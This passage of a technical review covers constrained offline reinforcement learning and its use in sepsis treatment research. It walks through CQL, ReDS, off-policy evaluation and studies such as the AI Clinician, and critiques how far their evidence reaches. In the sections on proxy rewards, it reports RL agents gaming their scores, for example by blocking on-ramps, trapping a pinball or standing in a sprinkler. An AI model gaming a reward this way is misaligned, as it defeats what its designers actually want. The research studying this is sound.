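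Wu and colleagues found that many refinements in earlier methods made little difference. One such method, BEAR, was supposed to keep divergence below a fixed limit by raising the penalty whenever the agent exceeded it. In their runs the penalty kept rising, which implied that the agent almost never met the limit. A designer who relied on that limit as a safety bound would have been wrong about what the agent was doing. The choice of divergence measure also seemed to matter little. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recounts that the BRAC experiments compared three measures and none was consistently best.

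Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the idea to one extra term. Their method, TD3+BC, maximizes

λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

where π(s) is the program's action, a is the recorded one and λ sets how much the estimated value counts. It matched the best methods of 2021 in less than half the computing time, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents it as a strong baseline.

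Averaged over the experts' actions in one situation, the squared term equals (π(s) − m)² + s², where m is their mean and s² now stands for their variance. The program can't change the variance, so only the distance from the mean affects its choice. With the ten doctors, the term pulls the program towards 775 mL, which none of them chose, and it pulls equally strongly whether their standard deviation is 362 mL or 100 mL. A method can therefore stay close to experts while ignoring how much they disagree.

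Fujimoto and Gu also noticed that a finished offline policy with a reasonable average score could still do badly in some episodes. This happened with every offline method they tested, while policies that had learned by acting were much steadier. An average score in simulation can therefore hide the failures that would matter most in a hospital.

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, corrects the values themselves. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, lower the values of actions that the program favours and raise those of actions in the records. In the simplest case, each update subtracts

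w(π(a)/D(a) − 1)

from the value of action a. Here π(a) is the program's probability of taking it, D(a) is the recorded people's probability and w is the penalty weight. If the program always gives 1500 mL, which a tenth of the doctors chose, it loses 9w. If it always gives 500 mL, it loses 2.3w. Kumar and colleagues proved that, with a large enough weight, the program's estimate of its own performance is at most its true performance. They also reported that CQL was the only method to beat plain imitation on a number of datasets collected from people.

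*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the deduction, averaged over the program's own choices, is w times the chi-squared divergence, Σπ(a)²/D(a) − 1. CQL is therefore also a distribution constraint, although it never compares the two policies directly.

### What a KL penalty does to the experts' choices

With KL divergence as the penalty, one can write down the best policy exactly. In a single situation, the program maximizes

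Σ π(a) [Q(a) − w ln(π(a)/D(a))]

Define a candidate policy

π\*(a) = D(a) exp(Q(a)/w) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Using this definition to replace D(a) turns the quantity to be maximized into

w ln Z − w KL(π, π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy. Its probabilities are the experts' probabilities, each multiplied by exp(value/penalty weight) and then rescaled to sum to 1. Over a series of decisions, the formula still holds if the values include later penalties.

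Suppose the five volumes from 250 to 1500 mL have values of 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0. With w = 1, the probability of 750 mL rises from 20% to 45%, and that of 1500 mL falls from 10% to 3%. With w = 0.5, these probabilities become 70% and 0.6%. An action that starts with zero probability stays at zero, however high its estimated value. A rare action can become more probable than a common one if its value is higher by a large enough margin relative to w.

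### When experts agree in some situations and not in others

If a policy always takes an action that experts take 2% of the time, its KL divergence from the experts is ln(1/0.02), or 3.9 nats. For an action they take 25% of the time, the divergence is 1.4 nats. A KL penalty therefore discourages the rarer action more, as it should, but it multiplies both divergences by the same weight, which may be too strong in one situation and too weak in another.

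Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL with Realistic Datasets*, illustrate this with driving. Nearly everyone stops at a red light, but drivers merge onto a motorway in many ways, and some of these are dangerous. To add invented numbers, suppose 2% of recorded drivers run the light and 25% merge well. Suppose also that the program values each of these actions one point above the alternatives. It is right about merging well but wrong about running the light, because the records contain too few examples. The formula then gives these results:

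| Penalty weight | Merges well | Runs the light |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90% | 36% |
| 1 | 48% | 5% |
| 3 | 32% | 3% |

The program needs a low weight at the motorway and a high one at the light, so no single weight works for both. A support constraint with a 5% threshold does better here because it forbids running the light and lets the program merge well every time. But this works only because merging well is more common than running the light. If only 2% of drivers merged well, the same threshold would forbid that too.

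Singh and colleagues call data like these heteroskedastic, meaning that the amount of variation differs between situations. To measure this, they take the chi-squared divergence between the new policy and the recorded one in each situation, divide it by how often the situation occurs in the data, and take the square root. They then average the squared difference in this value between pairs of situations. The result is zero if the value is the same in every situation, even when the new policy is far from the recorded one.

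They proved that the more uneven the divergence, the larger the penalty weight must be to guarantee a given level of safety, and that a larger weight reduces the possible improvement. The proof concerns what such methods can guarantee, so experiments were needed to show whether they fail in practice.

The first experiment used a maze of narrow corridors and wide rooms. The recorded behaviour always headed for the goal in the corridors, but in the rooms it was varied and mostly bad, with an 80% bias towards moving away from the goal. CQL and another method that stays close to the records got stuck at every penalty setting the researchers tried. A strong penalty made the program copy the wandering in the rooms, and a weak one let it hit the corridor walls.

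Their own method, ReDS, changes which values CQL lowers. It trains a second model, ρ, to pick out recorded actions that are common but have low estimated value, and then lowers values half according to the program's policy and half according to ρ. The deduction becomes

w((π(a) + ρ(a))/(2D(a)) − 1)

In the motorway example, suppose ρ gives merging well a probability of 10%. If the program always merges well, that action has a disadvantage of 4w under plain CQL and 1.6w under ReDS. If the program always runs the red light and ρ gives that a probability of 1%, ReDS reduces the disadvantage from 50w to about 25w, which is still a strong deterrent. The disadvantage becomes small for good recorded actions but remains infinite for actions with no records. In the maze, ReDS reached the goal 80% of the time.

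### Results in mazes, with robot arms and on Atari

Singh and colleagues then made uneven datasets for harder tasks. In one task, a simulated four-legged "ant" crossed medium and large mazes. The "noisy" records contained random errors whose size depended on location, and the "biased" records also had a strong systematic push whose direction varied across the maze. In the other tasks, a simulated robot arm worked from camera images. Its records came from scripts that grasped objects competently but placed them poorly. When the arm had to put an object in a tray, for example, the script was biased towards the wrong place 85% of the time.

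| Task | CQL | ReDS |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze, noisy | 55 | 73 |
| Ant, medium maze, biased | 73 | 74 |
| Ant, large maze, noisy | 42 | 53 |
| Ant, large maze, biased | 50 | 45 |
| Arm, pick and place | 6.5% | 15.1% |
| Arm, sorting, easy | 31.2% | 31.4% |
| Arm, sorting, hard | 6.1% | 23.1% |

ReDS's gains were largest where the records were most uneven. The standard deviation of the divergence was about 60 in the hard sorting task and 8 in the easy one, where ReDS made practically no difference. ReDS did worse than CQL in the large biased maze. BEAR and another method that also aim to enforce support constraints scored zero in all four ant tasks, so aiming to enforce these constraints isn't enough on its own.

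The Atari experiments used a log of everything a game-playing program did while it learned. In *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), agents trained on the same log had beaten the fully trained program in some games. Singh and colleagues spliced the log so that the early part of each game came from a skilled, consistent version of the program and the later part from a worse, more random one. ReDS scored higher than CQL overall across ten games, both when two versions were mixed and when five were.

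These records do contain a shared error, because the scripts mostly put objects in the wrong place. The program still improved on them, succeeding 15.1% of the time in the tray task against 4% for the recorded behaviour. It could improve because some records included the right placement and a reward for it. In the worked model's terms, the shared error was large, but the spread was wide enough to include the best action. If every script had missed the tray, the program could not have found it under any support constraint.

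*Supported Value Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao et al., 2023) describes a method that is guaranteed to keep improving until it reaches the best policy within the records' support, but can't improve beyond that. This policy can be better than any single demonstrator, for example by combining one driver's merging with another's braking, but it can't include a manoeuvre that nobody performed.

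On standard benchmarks, a simple method can achieve much of the improvement over the recorded behaviour. Singh and colleagues added up scores for six walking and running datasets. Imitating all the records gave 296, imitating only the best-scoring tenth gave 492, and ReDS gave 550. Selecting the best tenth therefore achieved about three quarters of ReDS's gain over imitating all the records. These datasets were also much less uneven than the new ones, which may explain why earlier comparisons showed little benefit from support constraints.

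In the ant and arm experiments, the researchers saved several versions of each program during training, ran them all in the simulator, and reported the best. They did this for every method, so the comparison is fair, but the scores show what the methods can achieve when someone can choose well among the saved versions. A hospital can't try several policies on patients to see which one works.

### When missing data look like agreement

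A program usually has to estimate how much experts vary, and that estimate can be wrong where it has little data. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict an expert's action as a bell curve. In situations unlike the demonstrations, the predicted spread shrank to almost nothing. An agent relying on that prediction would therefore treat a situation no expert had faced as one in which all experts agree.

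For two bell curves with the same spread σ and means d apart, the KL divergence is d²/(2σ²). Suppose the agent's average dose is 300 mL from the predicted one. If σ is 362 mL, as for the ten doctors, the divergence is 0.34 nats. If the network wrongly shrinks σ to a tenth of that, about 36 mL, the divergence rises to about 34 nats, and the penalty keeps the agent very close to a dose that is only a guess. Rudner and colleagues found that this made learning slow and unstable. They fixed the problem, and got much better policies, by using a different kind of model whose predicted spread grows away from the data. Their agents had a chance to recover because they could keep practising in the simulator, which an offline program cannot do.

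### When the score leaves something out

All these methods assume that the recorded reward measures what the designer wants. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies the case where it doesn't. The programs in its experiments could practise freely but received only a proxy, a score that imperfectly represents the true reward. The paper defines a proxy as reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations and actions that arise under a reference policy. In traffic, for example, higher average speed correlates with shorter journeys when people drive normally. But a program that maximized speed learned to block a motorway's on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway flowed freely while cars on the ramps never moved.

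Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the program should stay close to the reference policy in the situations it reaches as well as in its actions. In their simulation of type 1 diabetes, the true reward measured the patient's health, but the proxy put more weight on the cost of insulin. A program could give only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at any given glucose level and still, over time, let the patient's glucose move far outside the healthy range.

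They therefore compare occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each combination of situation and action, with later moments counting for less. To compare them, they train a classifier to distinguish the new policy's combinations from the reference policy's, and penalize the program when the classifier can easily tell them apart.

They use chi-squared divergence because it gives a guarantee. Express the proxy and the true reward in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy, and let r be their correlation. Subtracting r times the true reward from the proxy leaves a remainder with variance 1 − r². A new policy with chi-squared divergence χ² from the reference policy can raise the average of this remainder by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Any further gain in the proxy must come from the true reward, so

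true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

Suppose r is 0.8 and the new policy raises the proxy by 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 0.25, the true reward rises by at least 0.25 standard deviations. If χ² is 1, the bound is negative, so the true reward may have fallen.

Chi-squared divergence also penalizes rare actions far more heavily than KL divergence does. An agent that takes a one-in-a-million action 20% of the time stays within a KL limit of 2.30 nats, but its chi-squared divergence is about 40,000.

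The researchers tested five environments. Two were the traffic and diabetes simulations. The third simulated a pandemic, with a proxy that ignored the political cost of restrictions. In the fourth, a robot on a small grid earned proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler that made every tomato look watered. The fifth was a chatbot, with a small model of human preferences as the proxy and a larger one standing in for the true reward. The table shows the median true reward, where higher is better.

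| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy alone | χ² on actions | χ² on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as actions | not tested |
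| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every program ended up worse than the reference policy. In the diabetes simulation, a penalty on actions alone prevented this but gave no improvement over the reference policy, while a penalty on both situations and actions recovered about 86% of the gain available from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, the same penalty recovered only about 11%. For the chatbot, the two penalties are equivalent because it gives a single reply to each prompt and its actions don't affect which situations it meets next.

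KL divergence over situations and actions did nearly as well in the diabetes simulation, at −48.9, so what was compared mattered more there than which divergence was used. The table shows the best penalty weight for each method, which the researchers found using the true reward. The theory gives a recommended weight, but calculating it requires r, which a designer could measure only if they could already measure the true reward. The guarantee is also relative to the reference policy, so if that policy keeps every patient's glucose too high, a program can satisfy the bound and still leave it too high.

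### Who made the recordings

Very few of these experiments used records of people. Wu and colleagues trained programs halfway on four simulated robots, then added random noise to their actions. Singh and colleagues used scripts, added noise and spliced logs. A researcher who generates variation this way decides in advance where it occurs and how large it is. This variation can imitate individual deviations very well, and even a fixed bias. But the simulations have no equivalent of the errors made by doctors who share a mistaken theory, which are related across many situations and also affect what the doctors record as success.

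Carey used human demonstrations in three tasks where the score differed from the true goal. In Mountain Car, a car between two hills should reach the finish quickly, but the score measured how far right it was at each step. In Hopper, a simulated robot should travel forward without falling, but the score measured how far it leaned forward. Video Pinball used the game's own score, but players were supposed to avoid trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it can earn points indefinitely.

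Programs that maximized the score found these loopholes. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, Hopper leaned over and fell, and the pinball program trapped the ball. Quantilizers, which imitated only the best-scoring demonstrations, achieved more of the true goal than the maximizing programs in all three tasks.

The quantilizers, however, mostly failed to beat imitation of all the demonstrators. A quantilizer did substantially better only in Hopper, and only when it imitated the top 1% of the demonstrations. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse. One of those tasks, Pinball, was the only one that met the conditions of the quantilizer theorem, so the results matched the theory poorly. Carey's explanation for Hopper is that the people whose robots leaned further forward also tended to perform better, so selecting by the score selected better demonstrations. In Laidlaw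 and colleagues' terms, the proxy correlated with the true reward under human behaviour.

Carey personally recorded all the Mountain Car runs and many of the Hopper runs, and presumably knew exactly what the score left out, so the demonstrations could supply it. None of the three tasks tests what happens when the demonstrations leave out the same thing as the score.

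## Hospital records: policies limited to what clinicians already do

Hospital records contain only what doctors did and how their patients fared, so researchers must use the same records both to define the permissible set and to test the policy that uses it. Most of the studies below use MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care stays at a Boston hospital, and most are about fluid and vasopressors.

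### The AI Clinician's cut-off of five

The AI Clinician of 2018 set the pattern for this work. Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, rebuilt it from its published code, using 20,090 admissions of adults with sepsis. The program divides each stay into at most 20 steps of four hours. It sorts patients into 750 clusters by age, blood pressure, laboratory results and other measurements, and treats all patients in a cluster as being in the same state. At each step it chooses one of 25 actions, each combining one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. The lowest level is none, and the other four divide the doses that doctors gave into quarters. The program gains 100 points if the patient is alive after 90 days and loses 100 if not.

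Before the program learns anything, the code deletes every action that doctors took fewer than five times in a given state. To be kept, an action must make up at least 25% of the records in a state with 20 records, but only 0.8% in a state with 632. A fixed minimum count therefore becomes less strict as the database grows, even if no doctor changes practice.

The original paper reported that the program's policy had a higher estimated value than the doctors' own. In a second, larger database from other American hospitals, mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors gave the doses the program would have chosen. On average, the program recommended more vasopressor and less fluid than doctors gave. In their 2019 reply to critics, Komorowski and colleagues called the work a proof of concept and said it was far from ready for use on patients.

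### What the program learned from six survivors

Ji and colleagues looked for states in which the program recommended something rare and much more aggressive than usual care, then read the medical notes of patients in those states. One patient was a woman recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Doctors most often gave patients in her state 30 mL of fluid, about enough to keep a drip line open, and no vasopressor. The program recommended 848 mL and a vasopressor. Her scans had shown signs of fluid on the lungs and her doctors were giving her drugs to remove fluid, so the recommendation would probably have made her worse.

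Doctors had chosen the recommended treatment for six patients in her state, a number just above the cut-off, and all six had survived. Of the 161 who received the usual treatment, 13 (8%) had died. The program therefore rated the recommended treatment as better. But if both treatments carried the same 8% risk of death, all six patients would survive about 60% of the time. Even if the recommended treatment doubled the risk, all six would survive about 35% of the time.

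Ji and colleagues found similar cases when they examined the 100 states in which doctors had most rarely done what the program recommended. On average, each state had 6.4 records of the recommended treatment and 154.5 of the usual one. The usual treatment included no vasopressor in 99 of these states, yet the program recommended one in 87 of them and a large dose in 49. These states made up about a quarter of all the recorded steps. A minimum of five records was too low to stop the program from overrating rarely used treatments.

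The program's forecasts were also clinically implausible. Doctors normally wean patients off vasopressors and watch them before they leave intensive care. In the training records that ended in discharge and survival, 4.9% of patients were still on a vasopressor at the last step, compared with 52.8% in the program's simulated stays. Ji and colleagues attribute this partly to how the code handled long stays. It cut them off after 20 steps and attached the 90-day outcome, so the program learned that a critically ill patient might be discharged at any moment. The program also forecast survival in all five simulations of a man with advanced lung cancer, who had in fact died after he, his family and his doctors chose comfort care. It had no information about the tumour. A limit on actions can't catch such errors, since the forecasts are wrong even for permitted treatments.

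The cut-off also left some states with no permitted action. With 25 actions, a state can have 100 records without any action reaching five. In those states the code defaulted to no treatment, which is dangerous because doctors may almost never have withheld treatment from similar patients. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020), which used similar data, defaulted to the doctors' most frequent action instead. That is more sensible, although the most frequent action might have only four records behind it. Calling a doctor would be safer than either default, provided one is available.

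### Estimating results from other doctors' patients

Off-policy evaluation uses data produced by one policy to estimate how a different policy would perform. The usual method, importance sampling, gives each recorded patient a weight. For each decision in the stay, it divides the probability that the new policy would choose the doctor's action by the probability that doctors would choose it. The product of these ratios is the patient's weight, and the estimate is the weighted average of the patients' outcomes.

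Suppose 1,000 patients each need several decisions about fluid, and each time a fifth of the doctors choose 750 mL, as two of the ten doctors did. To test a policy of always giving 750 mL, researchers can use only the patients who received 750 mL every time. That leaves about 200 patients after one decision, 40 after two, 8 after three and one or two after four.

When weights are unequal rather than zero, researchers measure the loss with the effective sample size, the number of records that in effect inform the estimate:

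(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Ten patients with equal weights have an effective sample size of 10. If one has a weight of 91 and the other nine each have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is 1.2, because the result depends almost entirely on one patient.

A policy closer to the doctors' keeps more of the data. If it chooses 750 mL 36% of the time instead of the doctors' 20%, and lowers the shares of the other doses in proportion, 1,000 patients give an effective sample size of 862 after one decision and about 145 after 13.

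Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, measured how often patients' actual treatment matched a sepsis policy much like the AI Clinician's. Of 3,855 test patients, on average only 25 had received the treatment the policy recommended at every step. Those patients also had unusually short stays, of 3.7 steps compared with the normal 13. Even a policy of always doing what doctors most often did matched only 167 patients.

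One of their estimators ranked never treating anyone above every other policy. The only patients who matched that policy were those whose doctors had seen no need for fluid or vasopressors, and most of them survived. Critics of the AI Clinician had found the same result in their own version of the program. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the estimate for no treatment draws only on the healthiest patients, and that this bias can't explain their own policy's score because that policy often recommends treatment. Their reply explains why no treatment scores so well, but it doesn't show that the few patients who matched the program's advice were typical in other ways.

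The finding that mortality was lowest where doctors' doses matched the program's is weak evidence too. Gottesman and colleagues, who included Komorowski, drew the same kind of graph for a policy that picked doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. Both graphs showed the lowest mortality where the doses matched. Doctors give higher doses to sicker patients, who die more often, so a large gap between the given and recommended doses mostly indicates a very sick patient.

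They advised studying only actions that doctors had taken and policies similar to the doctors' own. Staying within the experts' range makes a policy testable, which is a separate benefit from making it safe.

### A hundred similar patients

A count of what doctors did in similar cases depends on how similarity is defined. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 clusters and repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the first policy on only 26% of treatment choices.

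Futoma and colleagues studied hypotension without using fixed clusters. For each hour of a patient's stay, their method, SODA-RL, finds the 100 most similar patient-hours in the training records, using a distance formula that the researchers weighted by hand for clinical importance. It then counts how often doctors took each action in those 100 cases and masks any action that falls below a minimum count, giving it a probability of zero. The researchers tried minimum counts of 1, 3 and 5, and reported results for 3.

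The data covered the first 72 hours of 10,142 intensive care stays, with 20 possible combinations of fluid and vasopressor each hour. The researchers trained policies in groups of four and, in most versions, rewarded them for resembling the doctors and for differing from each other. They used patients' outcomes only after training, to estimate how well each policy would do on 3,142 stays they had set aside, and they discarded any policy with an effective sample size below 50.

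Of the 28 policies trained with the mask, 22 passed this test, compared with two of the 28 trained without it. The doctors' own treatment scored 37.90. The groups of masked policies averaged between 34.25 and 38.29, and five of the six groups scored below the doctors. The two unmasked policies that passed averaged 41.74, but about 29,000 times they assigned a probability of more than 1% to an action the mask would have barred.

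That higher score is not evidence that the barred actions work. Suppose a policy gives half its patients 500 mL and the other half 3000 mL, a dose no recorded patient received. The estimate then comes entirely from patients who received 500 mL, and it would be the same even if 3000 mL killed everyone who received it.

The score also measures blood pressure rather than survival. A patient earns one point for each hour with a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg and less for lower pressures, with later hours counting slightly less. A patient who stayed above 65 mmHg for all 72 hours would score about 51. Vasopressors raise blood pressure whether or not they help the patient, so a policy could raise this score without improving survival. Komorowski and colleagues point to trials in which different blood pressure targets in sepsis made no difference to mortality, and to evidence that improving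 short-term measurements can worsen long-term survival. Futoma and colleagues chose blood pressure because it responds directly to these treatments, while death depends on many other factors.

In the paper's example of a 79-year-old patient with an acceptable blood pressure, the mask still allowed 14 of the 20 actions. One learned policy strongly favoured a low dose of vasopressor, another favoured a medium dose, and a third spread its choices over several other treatments. Futoma and colleagues present such policies as options for doctors to review, perhaps before a trial, and don't claim to have found the best treatment.

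Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation*, distinguish between how close a policy is to past behaviour and whether it can be tested. Where doctors vary a lot, researchers can test policies that are far from the average doctor's. A bad policy can also be easy to test. In the paper's example, an agent on a simulated map should head for the top right corner, but the recorded agents sometimes stepped left by mistake. Heading left and heading down were both wrong, but the researchers could evaluate a policy of heading left with more confidence because the records contained many steps left and few down.

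If many doctors give a harmful drug and many don't, researchers have a good chance of detecting the harm in medical records, provided the records include it and the two groups of patients are comparable. If every doctor gives the drug, researchers have no untreated patients for comparison. A frequency threshold, which permits any treatment doctors use often enough, allows the drug in both cases.

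### Sets based on estimated outcomes

Tang and colleagues allow an action if its estimated value, based on recorded outcomes, is close enough to that of the best action and doctors took it at least five times in that state. Suppose the program estimates values of 72, 79, 80, 77 and 60 for giving the ten doctors' patient 250, 500, 750, 1000 and 1500 mL. With a margin of 5%, the minimum value is 76, so the permissible set is 500, 750 and 1000 mL. It includes 750 mL even though that dose had fewer votes than 500 or 1000 mL. This method could also exclude a common treatment with bad recorded outcomes, which a rule that only counts choices can't do.

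The intended user is a doctor who picks from the set, perhaps to avoid a side effect or to respect the patient's wishes. This complicates the calculation, because a small loss at each step can add up. If a doctor gave up 5% of the achievable value at each of 20 steps, only 36% would remain. Tang and colleagues therefore assume that the user will always pick the worst permitted action later on. They include action a in state s if

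Q(s, a) ≥ (1 − ζ)V\*(s)

where V\*(s) is the value of treating the patient optimally from now on, ζ is the margin, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a now and the worst permitted action at every later step. They proved that exactly one such policy exists if no state can recur and no reward is negative. The sepsis data meet neither condition, because patients can return to an earlier state and a death scores −100.

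They applied the method to 20,940 patients with sepsis. At a margin of 5%, half the states had more than one permitted action. Healthier patients had more options on average, perhaps because their outcomes depend less on the exact dose. Many of the groupings, such as neighbouring volumes of fluid, made sense to the intensive care physician on the team.

Alarmingly, the program rated very high doses of both fluid and vasopressor as nearly equivalent to no treatment. Tang and colleagues suggest that doctors give such doses only to patients so ill that aggressive treatment and no treatment lead to similar results. But the rating could also be an error, because doctors choose these doses for reasons the database may omit. A doctor who saw both options would probably know which one was absurd for the patient, but an agent that treated all the options in the set as interchangeable might not.

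The estimated values also look suspiciously high. Survival scored 100 and death −100, and the doctors' patients averaged 73.1. The estimates for the program's best policy were 91.6 and 92.2. If we ignore the small discount for later outcomes, these figures imply that mortality would fall from about 13% to about 4% through changes in fluid and vasopressors alone. Tang and colleagues said that they were mainly testing whether the sets were reasonable, not looking for the best treatment. They reported an effective sample size of 2,801 out of 4,189 test patients, but this counts every usable record. Because they gave 1% of the probability to actions outside the recommended set, a patient whose doctor disagreed with the program could count as usable despite having a tiny weight.

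Another way to use outcomes is to decide which expert decisions to imitate. *Smart Imitator* (Perera, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that flags decisions that led to immediate harm when a better option was evident. It trains one policy to imitate these decisions and another to imitate the rest, then learns from the contrast what good treatment looks like. On 19,711 sepsis stays, estimated mortality was 19.6% lower than with the best competing method. Because the method evaluates each decision by its immediate effect, it could remove an obvious blunder but would probably miss an error that many clinicians make and whose harm appears days later, such as kidney damage from a starch-based fluid.

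### Keeping the patient within the data

All these sets limit only treatments. But as in the diabetes simulation, a series of nearly usual treatments can lead to a very unusual patient condition, where the program's predictions are guesses. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) therefore limits conditions as well. Its method, OGSRL, estimates how densely the records cover each combination of patient condition and treatment. It draws a boundary around the well-covered combinations, leaving a chosen small share of the records outside, and limits how often a policy may take simulated patients across it.

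OGSRL also has two physiological limits: oxygen saturation of at least 92% and urine output of at least 0.5 mL per kilogram of body weight per hour. These come from medical guidance rather than from records of what doctors did, so they might catch a harm that all the doctors cause, if it affects oxygen saturation or urine output. But they apply to expected totals over a stay, so the policy can still let some patients fall below them.

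The researchers tested the method on 18,923 sepsis stays. With the physiological limits but no boundary, the learned policy matched the doctors' decisions about 4 times in 100,000 and scored a tenth as high as they did on a measure based on organ function. With the boundary added, it matched their decisions 54.9% of the time and scored 51% higher than they did. The table compares four policies with the boundary to the doctors. Two were versions of CQL, trained directly on the records, and two were trained on simulated patients.

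| Policy | Agreement with doctors | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' treatment | | 6.32% |
| CQL | 90.9% | 5.53% |
| CQL variant | 82.7% | 5.17% |
| Practised on simulated patients | 57.1% | 2.32% |
| Same, with physiological limits | 54.9% | 1.38% |

The 78% reduction in mortality reported in the abstract is the fall from 6.32% to 1.38%. It was estimated in a simulator rather than measured in treated patients. The simulator predicts each patient's next condition from the most similar past cases, and the two policies with the lowest estimated mortality were trained on a simulator of the same kind. They may have found better treatments, or they may have learned to exploit the simulator's mistakes. Estimated mortality falls steadily down the table as agreement with the doctors falls, which one would expect in either case.

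Adding the boundary to the two CQL policies raised their estimated mortality slightly, from 4.86% to 5.53% and from 4.81% to 5.17%. The boundary may have ruled out some good treatments or removed some false optimism, but the simulator's results don't show which.

The simulated stays also last only 20 steps, so later deaths don't count. In Tang and colleagues' cohort from the same database, 13.8% of patients died in hospital. The 13 measurements that describe a patient in OGSRL don't include blood pressure, even though low blood pressure is the main reason doctors give vasopressors. Two patients can therefore look identical in OGSRL even if only one of them is in shock.

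### When the minority may be right

The most prominent recent study addresses a narrower question, when to add the drug vasopressin in treating septic shock. In this condition, sepsis causes dangerously low blood pressure, and doctors usually start with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may add vasopressin as a second. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a program to decide when to add it, and studied 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals. According to a summary from the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine (ESICM, 2025), they trained the program on 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals, then tested it on 628 others from those hospitals and 10,217 from elsewhere in the United States.

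Doctors gave vasopressin to 31% of patients, and the program would have given it to 87%. Lesnick reports in a summary of the study that the program would also have started it earlier, at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. When doctors' decisions matched the program's, patients had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital, after adjustment for other differences.

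A support constraint allows this change because a treatment that 31% of patients receive passes every threshold mentioned so far. A distribution constraint would discourage it because the program more than doubles the treatment's share. If the majority of doctors are wrong to withhold the treatment, an agent under a support constraint alone can follow the minority who give it, much as the simulated robot arm learned from the few recordings that put the object in the right place.

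Whether the majority is wrong remains unsettled. *ABC'S of AI*, a clinicians' guide to interpreting such studies, finds the benefit larger than expected and advises caution. Across randomized trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, patients given the drugs had 0.95 times the risk of death of other patients, with an uncertainty range from 0.87 to 1.04, which is compatible with no benefit. The guide adds that some trial subgroups and observational studies suggest that timing matters, which could explain the larger benefit from a better-timed start. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical care physician Natalie Achamallah cautions that the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes better decisions than clinicians. Lesnick calls the study interesting but not a reason to change practice yet.

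The guideline gives the majority little independent support. It suggests adding vasopressin at norepinephrine doses of 0.25 to 0.5, and the doctors' median of 0.37 is near the middle of that range. But *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* notes that the range came from expert practice, not randomized evidence, so doctors who follow it are partly following each other. Doctors in the randomized trial VANISH started vasopressin earlier, at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.16, according to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*.

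### How far the evidence has got

Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, ranks the evidence for such policies on six rungs. The first three are checking that the decision problem makes clinical sense, checking that the records can support the comparison, and estimating the policy's value. The fourth is testing whether the result holds when the hospital, patients and assumptions change. The fifth is a study in real use, and the sixth is monitoring after the policy enters routine care.

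By this measure, the studies above mostly stop at the third rung. The vasopressin study and the AI Clinician partly reached the fourth by using data from other hospitals. None of the studies changed a patient's treatment. Several also have gaps on lower rungs, such as OGSRL's missing blood pressure, a second-rung problem that a better estimate cannot fix. Zhao finds the same pattern across the field, which has many policies but little evidence about what happens when anyone uses them. Studies of acute care commonly train policies on one or two intensive care databases and compare their estimated scores.

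Zhao writes that cautious algorithms such as CQL reduce guesswork beyond the data, but that their caution is "not a certificate of clinical safety". Zhao treats a policy's distance from the doctors' behaviour as a sign of how much of the policy remains untested. The hospital studies support this more modest use of the experts' range better than they support treating the range as a safe zone. The mask in SODA-RL made policies testable, while the AI Clinician's looser cut-off allowed a treatment supported by data from only six patients.

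Zhao asks researchers to report the effective sample size, at least two kinds of off-policy estimate where feasible, and the share of decisions outside reliable support. Zhao also warns against expressing an absolute prohibition only as a large penalty, because a program may still take the prohibited action if the expected reward outweighs the penalty. Two of the policies in Yan and colleagues' table used such penalties to enforce the boundary.

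Even a perfect estimate would describe a program acting alone. Doctors who see a recommendation may accept, change, delay or ignore it, and Zhao points out that the policy patients receive is the joint result of the program's recommendations and the doctors' responses. The problem is especially clear with Tang and colleagues' sets, because the program leaves the final choice to the doctor, and past records can't show which of the permitted doses doctors would pick after seeing the list.

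## Guideline limits, expert panels and trials in patients

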